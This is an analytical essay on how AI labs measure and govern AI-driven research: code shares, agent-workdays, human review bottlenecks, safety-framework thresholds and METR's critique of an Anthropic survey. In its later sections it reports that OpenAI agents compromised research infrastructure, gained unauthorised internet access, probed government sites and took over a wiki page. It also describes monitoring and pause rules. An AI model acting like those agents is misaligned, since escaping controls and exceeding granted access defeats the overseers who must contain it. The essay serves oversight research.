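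In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he defended the 90 per cent prediction to Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, saying it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 per cent of all of Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Several news articles repeated the 90 per cent figure without that qualification.

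Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* challenged the claim soon afterwards. Redwood, a non-profit that works on AI safety, adopted what it considered the charitable reading, that Amodei had meant Anthropic, and still thought the prediction had failed. It separated three quantities:

- On a minority of teams, AI wrote around 90 per cent of the lines that people merged.
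- Across the whole company, AI wrote something like 50 per cent of merged lines.
- If all useful code counts, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away, the share was probably closer to 90 per cent than to 50.

Redwood argued that most people take "90 per cent of the code" to mean merged code. Its estimates were informed guesses based on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic's staff.

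Figures that Anthropic published later allow a rough check. Kwa (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, takes lines of code merged per contributor from Anthropic's charts and compares them with the level before 2025, when AI wrote very little. If each contributor still wrote as many lines without AI as before, everything above the old level came from AI:

AI share = 1 − 1 ÷ (output compared with the old level)

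| Quarter | Lines per contributor, compared with the old level | Implied AI share |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.5 times | 60% |
| January to March 2026 | 5.8 times | 83% |
| April to June 2026 | 8 times | 88% |

People probably wrote less code by hand than they used to, which would make the true share higher. One Anthropic employee said in May 2026 that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. If people wrote half as much by hand in late 2025 as before, the implied share for that quarter rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Redwood's figure of 50 per cent may therefore have been somewhat low, or may have described the weeks just before a rapid rise. Neither calculation supports a figure of 90 per cent across the company in October 2025.

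The forecast seems to have been late but not wildly wrong. Redwood guessed that a reasonable version of it would come true 9 to 15 months after March 2025 (December 2025 to June 2026). An implied share of at least 88 per cent by the second quarter of 2026 fits the later part of that range.

Redwood also asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure in an official document and explain what it covered. In June 2026, Anthropic did much of this in a footnote to *When AI builds itself*. Its leaders' estimates of 90 per cent or more include scripts and experimental code, while its figure of more than 80 per cent covers only code merged to production and counts only the lines it can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and the remaining lines include code that other software generated.

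The broader figure may be more important for oversight. Scripts and experimental code often never reach a pull request, so they miss the review that comes before a merge, but researchers still draw conclusions from their output. In the near-duplicate filter example, the agent halved the batch size in this kind of code. An outsider can infer very little about who checked the rest of Claude's work from the fact that it wrote 80 per cent of the merged code.

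### Why a high share need not mean a large gain

Redwood guessed that even if AI did write 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, the company's engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Suppose an engineer writes 1,000 useful lines a week by hand, and agents now add 9,000 lines of tools and charts that nobody would have bothered to write before, so that AI writes 90 per cent of the total. The value of the code rises by only 45 per cent if each added line is worth a twentieth as much as one of the engineer's, but by 180 per cent if each is worth a fifth as much.

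Code can be well written and still not be worth much, so the gain could be small without a large fall in the quality of Anthropic's code. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people have used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. A reviewer could find nothing wrong with either. One of Redwood's readers argued that quality would have had to fall a long way for the gain to be so small, because merged code has to meet a company's standards. The reader expected a gain of at least four times if AI wrote 90 per cent of committed code.

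Some of the additional work is valuable, however. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and nobody would have assigned a person to it for that long. As another reader commented on Redwood Research's blog, a measure of the fraction of work that AI does ignores how AI changes which work a company takes on.

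Anthropic's other headline figure, eight times as much code per engineer, measures volume directly but has similar problems. The baseline varies even within *When AI builds itself*, which compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 in one place and with 2021 to 2025 in another. Fortune (2026) gave the baseline as the period before 2025. The choice of baseline probably makes little difference, because output per engineer was flat until 2025. The figure also depends on who is counted. According to Kwa, Anthropic's chart counts anyone who wrote code in the past twelve months as an active contributor. If salespeople start making small fixes with Claude, the average falls even if engineers produce as much as before.

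Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa tried to estimate the real gain with a standard economic model, in which a researcher's output depends on both coding and other work. In its simplest form:

gain in output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code gives an overall gain of about 2.8 times (8^0.5). The gain is smaller because someone still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results. Kwa found that this estimate hardly changes if extra code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this simple model assumes.

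Adjusting for longer code reduces the estimate further. In a METR experiment in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 gives about 4.4, and the formula then gives a gain of about 2.1. Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, then gives between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa settles on a central estimate of roughly 2.5, but stresses that this is a personal view and that others at METR disagree.

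The estimated gain depends heavily on which employee's work is measured. For an engineer who used to spend 80 per cent of the time coding, the simple formula gives a gain of 5.3 times, or 3.3 times after allowing for longer code. Redwood and its reader could therefore both be roughly right about different employees.

Asking employees doesn't settle the question either. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Such estimates can be wrong. In METR's 2025 experiment, AI made developers about 20 per cent slower, but they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Those developers had much less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have now.

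The amount of code matters for oversight even when the gain is small. The engineer's 9,000 lines of marginal tools still need review if they are going into the shared codebase, and any of them could contain a security hole. If she spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 and everyone now merges eight times as much, she would need the whole working day to read it at the same pace.

Anthropic reported in June that human code review had become a new bottleneck. This is mildly reassuring, because review can only delay the work if changes wait for a person to look at them. If a later report says the bottleneck is gone, readers would need to know whether the company found better checks or stopped waiting for human review.

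### OpenAI's agent-workdays and spending

OpenAI's September 2026 report measures how much its researchers use agents rather than how much code the agents write. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than people's working time.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure amounts to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day and includes subagents as well as the agents that people start themselves. An agent that spends four hours on a wrong approach still adds half a workday, so the figure does not mean that agents do three times as much research as people.

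The average also hides how people divide their attention. Here are two imaginary groups of 100 researchers, both with 3.1 agent-workdays per person:

| | Even use | Uneven use |
|---|---|---|
| Most researchers | 100 people with 3.1 agent-workdays each | 90 people with 1 each |
| Heavy users | None | 10 people with 22 each |
| Total agent-workdays | 310 | 310 |
| Most time a heavy user could give each agent-workday | Not applicable | 22 minutes |

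In the first group, each researcher could spend more than two and a half hours watching each eight hours of agent work. In the second group, agents working for the heavy users do 71 per cent of all the work. Even if those users did nothing else all day, they could spend at most 22 minutes watching each eight hours of that work.

OpenAI's spending figures suggest that AI use within the company is uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. For every 100 researchers, the top ten therefore used at least $70,000 a day between them, while the bottom 50 used no more than about $30,000. The most useful addition would be how much human review the heaviest users' agents receive.

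The dollar amounts are what an outside customer would pay, not what the AI costs OpenAI. If the company halved its prices, the dollar amount for the same work would also halve. The amounts are also hard to apply to a typical scientist, because OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The measurements cover most of the organisation's use of coding agents.

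OpenAI used tokens to measure how much of each kind of work researchers delegate, and a decision takes far fewer tokens than a program. By this measure, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026, and high-level planning was still a tiny one in August. But an agent might write 200,000 tokens of code and then one sentence recommending which of two training methods to pursue. That sentence would barely change the breakdown, even if the researcher adopted the recommendation without checking it. The small share for planning is therefore weak evidence that agents have little influence on the direction of research.

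One of the report's less prominent findings may be more informative about oversight. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as a sign that agents have relieved a bottleneck, and it probably is. But a colleague who helped fix a crashed run also saw how the experiment was set up, and might have noticed an unfair comparison. Counts of formal reviews would not include that kind of check, so the figures would not show its loss.

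OpenAI reused the agent-workday figure in a later post for businesses to support the argument that more capable models make more work worth paying for. The post gives the date and the eight-hour definition, but a customer could easily mistake running time for a measure of results.

Companies also choose what to disclose, so a voluntary report can leave out events that readers would want to know about even if every number in it is accurate. Shortly before OpenAI released its report, evidence emerged that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed the incident, according to Fortune.

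### Which figures bear on oversight

Most of the published figures measure output or use. The share of code written by AI, lines of code per engineer, agent-workdays and spending help show how much work there is to oversee, but not how much oversight takes place. The same is true of Google's report that agents and engineers completed one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier.

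A few figures describe what people or monitors did. They include OpenAI's data on how often people intervened in long tasks, and Anthropic's data on how long Claude Code runs last, how often its monitors block actions, and what share of its changes received substantive review comments. Google also says that engineers review or approve AI-generated code, but it gives no data to support this.

Anthropic's success rates don't measure oversight, though they are easy to misread that way. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of employees' sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as successful if the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. As with OpenAI's data on interventions, the rate would rise if agents improved, but it could also rise if users overlooked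 mistakes.

For the three main measures, no company appears to have published a figure that covers its own AI research:

| Measure | Nearest published information | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of experiments launched without human sign-off | OpenAI's trend in experiments per person, and DeepMind's statement that agents choose some experiments | How many launches a person approved, and how much computing power the others used |
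| Length of unsupervised runs | Anthropic's turn lengths for Claude Code, and its count of interventions per employee session | Time between human contacts for research agents, including those that run overnight or on a schedule |
| Human review time per AI-produced change | Anthropic's share of changes with substantive comments, and Google's assurances | Minutes of human reading, and how they vary with the risk of the change |

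No company appears to have published the share of planted faults that its reviewers and monitors catch, or the share of actions that were unapproved, weighted by consequence.

A company could make its usual headline figure, the share of code written by AI, much more informative by adding two sentences. An imaginary lab might write: "In August, agents wrote 85 per cent of the lines merged to our main codebase, according to their session logs. People reviewed 40 per cent of the changes that contained those lines, for a median of four minutes each. Agents launched 60 per cent of our experiments without a person approving the run or batch, and those experiments used 12 per cent of our experimental computing power." The lab's review tool and scheduler would already hold most of the data.

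## Setting limits and deciding what happens when they are crossed

Suppose a lab reports that people review 40 per cent of its agents' changes, and a year later the figure is 15 per cent. Nobody has to act on the drop unless someone set a minimum beforehand. To turn a measure into a rule, a company or government has to choose an indicator, a trigger value, a response and someone entitled to check.

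| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of edits to training and monitoring code that merge without human approval |
| Trigger value | More than 2 per cent in any week |
| Response | Auto-approve goes off for that code, and no large training run starts until a person has read the unapproved edits |
| Checker | An outside evaluator who can read the merge records and publish a finding |

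The trigger value is usually the hardest part to justify. A lab can base it on tests with planted faults. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the faults when they read up to 30 changes a day, but only 35 per cent when they read more, the lab has a reason to set the limit at 30 changes a day. Comprehension audits avoid this problem because their trigger is a team's failure to explain its work.

A lab's response to a crossed limit should depend on how reliable the measure is. If a lab checks ten measures every week, and ordinary variation pushes each one past its limit 1 per cent of the time, it will get about five false alarms a year. That is tolerable if each alarm takes an afternoon to investigate, but not if each one stops all training.

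### Minimums, triggers and limits on serious actions

A fixed minimum might require people to review at least 20 per cent of AI-produced changes. This rule is easy to state and check, but careful reviews would take a lot of staff time. At 30,000 changes a day, roughly the volume in Anthropic's main codebase in September, spending twelve minutes on each review would take 1,200 hours a day. A company could still meet the minimum by approving each change in five seconds, which would take a little over eight hours a day, or by choosing the most trivial changes to review.

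A trigger for an investigation suits ambiguous measures, such as review time. If minutes per change fall by a third in a quarter, the rule might require the lab to test its reviewers with planted faults and report the result within 30 days. A fall of 10 per cent each quarter would never set off this trigger, even though review time would be down by 57 per cent after two years. To catch such slow declines, the lab should also compare each quarter with a fixed starting point.

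The narrowest option is to require human approval only for the most serious actions, such as editing a reward function or switching off a monitor. A company can write this into its AI permission list. If agents take 100 such actions a week, an hour of expert review for each would total 100 hours, which a large lab can easily staff. The limit fails if someone misclassifies a dangerous action, and it doesn't address small changes that add up. A sensible lab would therefore combine strict approval for serious actions with investigation triggers for everything else.

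### The dispute over mandatory approval

Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action because it considers being able to intervene more important. Its argument is based mostly on how experienced programmers use Claude Code. But Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the output before release. People may be slower to move from approving actions to monitoring them where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, as in much AI research. In the near-duplicate filter example, no automatic test would have detected the halved batch size.

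Competition between developers is the best argument for a binding minimum. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic no longer promises to meet its full safety recommendations on its own. It reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic would prefer third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Its concern about less careful developers also supports a minimum that binds its competitors.

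Companies also find it hard to enforce their own rules under pressure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects that if a frontier lab's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He argues that companies should honour thresholds even then, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons why a particular case doesn't count. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax a rule, since nobody would adopt a strict one that could never change. But he wants much stronger evidence before they relax one in response to a pending event.

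Anthropic's argument is convincing against a minimum that covers every action, but much less convincing against one that covers a few dangerous actions. A regulator could make Anthropic's own standard binding by requiring a company to show, in unannounced tests, that its staff can stop a faulty agent within 30 minutes at any hour.

### A red line for AI that improves AI

In March 2024, an international group of scientists meeting in Beijing called for a red line: no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The group included winners of the Turing Award, a leading computer science prize.

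Deciding what counts as approval is difficult. In the filter example, the researcher explicitly approved the merge, so her agent stayed within the limit, even though she didn't know how it had produced the result. An agent that tidied a training script under auto-approve might have crossed the limit.

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what meaningful approval requires. The paper resulted from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. It proposes four minimum measures, each with a deadline that depends on what agents can do.

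| Deadline | What developers should have in place |
|---|---|
| Before agents automate most of a company's research and engineering | A thorough understanding of the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe |
| The same | Tools that detect agents seriously misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs |
| Before agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities | Rapid disclosure to their home government of potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research |
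| The same | Security that prevents both people and AI systems from stealing critical AI software |

The first measure is the most relevant to approval. Clymer and colleagues want developers to know the facts and understand how their models are made. They also want developers not to let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. By that standard, a signature from someone who has read only an agent's summary would not be enough for a safety-critical change.

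A company has reached the first deadline when giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Nobody will run that experiment, and estimates differ. Kwa's central estimate is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, which implies that giving up AI would reduce their output by 60 per cent. If losing half the staff would reduce output by about 50 per cent, Anthropic has passed the deadline by that estimate. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company said its research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, which implies a loss of less than 50 per cent.

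The later deadline arrives when agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing power and help from only a handful of people. Clymer and colleagues suggest no specific metric for this deadline because the evidence needed is hard to specify in advance.

The proposal describes both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". It therefore lacks two parts of a rule, because it gives nobody the right to check and includes no response if a developer reaches a threshold unprepared. The indicators it suggests for the first deadline, such as how much code agents write on their own and how helpful staff find the agents, measure automation rather than oversight.

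### Thresholds in company frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, has two tests for automated AI R&D. The first is whether Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is whether the rate of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation. For the second test, the company compares current progress with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.

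Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If a combined measure of computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

For models past this threshold, Anthropic plans what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. It would publish the findings, subject to outside review. Anthropic adds that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. The share of serious actions taken without human approval would be a good candidate.

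The company's August 2026 risk report kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had noticeably less conviction in that rating because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Two months later, METR found that development was moving at around twice the pace of a year earlier. The policy's trigger is a similar speedup, but it uses a different baseline and also depends on whether automation is responsible.

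The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement as one of three main categories of risk, and it has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities when it published that version.

The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects to one sign of OpenAI's Critical level, progress at five times the usual pace for several months, because seven months at that pace would bring almost three years of progress before anyone had to act. It also says that OpenAI never defined its terms precisely and that no outsider evaluated GPT-5.5 for self-improvement. It proposes halting when METR's time horizon passes two months, with an independent body as the judge. This would add the missing independent check, but time horizons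 have become imprecise and don't measure oversight. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, as quoted by Clymer and colleagues, describes the danger as the misuse of models that can accelerate AI progress, which could lead to other powerful models being acquired or spread unsafely. That description does not clearly cover unintentional mistakes by the company's own AI agents.

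None of the three companies appears to use a review ratio or a measure of autonomy as a threshold. Their thresholds concern what models can do and the speed of progress. The imaginary lab Birch, whose agents launch every experiment without approval, could stay below all of these thresholds because its research is slow.

### Why METR found a staff survey weak evidence

Applying a threshold based on models' capabilities requires evidence of what they can do. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

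In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) described several problems with the survey. The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40 per cent, the survey would have recorded 16 answers of "unlikely", which would have looked reassuring.

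Five employees did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to ask what they had meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic's summary had counted this as a "no". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But following up only with people whose answers implied more risk can only correct errors that overstated the risk. If two of the other 11 had misread the question and underestimated the model, nobody would have found out.

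The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. According to its introduction, the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and the key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge AI's effect on their own work, because the developers in its 2025 experiment had judged it badly.

METR also objected, more broadly, that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out danger. AI could carry out all of the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Progress could then become dramatically faster without the model meeting the survey's test.

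METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that the model had automated any key field. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1 per cent. Launch records and review logs would also have been useful, because they don't depend on employees' guesses.

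### What OpenAI stopped, and where the computing power went

OpenAI's first pause in 2026 followed an incident rather than the crossing of a threshold. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down its training environments. It also stopped frontier models from running on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access.

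OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which work could restart. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Until 6 August, most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

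The next restriction did come from a threshold. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, which was enough to trigger tighter security. If the rule had required proof, the model would have stayed in less secure environments while the company kept testing. On 18 August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and many Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure environments. Safety and alignment work had priority in the move.

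The following week, Astra's computing power for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent, while other models' rose by 17.2 per cent. OpenAI calculates that this rise offset about 85 per cent of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra's share of the total fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The restriction worked as a security measure because it kept a risky model out of weaker environments, but it would have done little to slow AI development overall.

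OpenAI also adopted a rule for future alerts. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI can tolerate pausing when an alert is unresolved because the rule stops only one activity, not the whole company. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

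Despite these measures, an agent under test gained unauthorised access to the internet on 20 September, and OpenAI paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap in its controls and doing more red-teaming, meaning simulated attacks on its own systems. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

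The restart conditions are specific enough to test, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). A company can act quickly on its own, but outsiders then have to take its word that its new controls work.

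### Who sees the numbers

A company can publish its figures, report them confidentially to a government, or let evaluators examine them inside the company. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself. Published figures let anyone compare companies, but a company has good reason to leave out details that would help competitors or attackers.

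Confidential reports to governments can include more. Besides incidents and AI's part in high-stakes decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest reporting how a company divides its computing power and how much of its R&D spending goes on capital. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments could also test models that companies use only internally and interview technical staff. In April 2025, when they wrote, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before release. They add that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly. Without such powers, an official who learned that a lab had stopped reviewing changes to its reward functions might only be able to ask it to resume.

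Evaluators inside a company can check the records behind a figure, but so far they work on terms the company accepts. METR reviewed the February risk report under a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information, and Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the whole review. Anthropic did neither, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out, according to thezvi. METR later reviewed that report's section on automated R&D. METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI before the model's release, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

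Some legal duties already exist. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as regulation that builds on companies' safety frameworks. But as of December 2026, no law appears to set a minimum for human review of AI research or to require companies to report how many experiments their agents launch without approval. Lawmakers could start modestly by requiring confidential reports on actions in the most serious category and giving an outside evaluator the right to check those reports against the logs.
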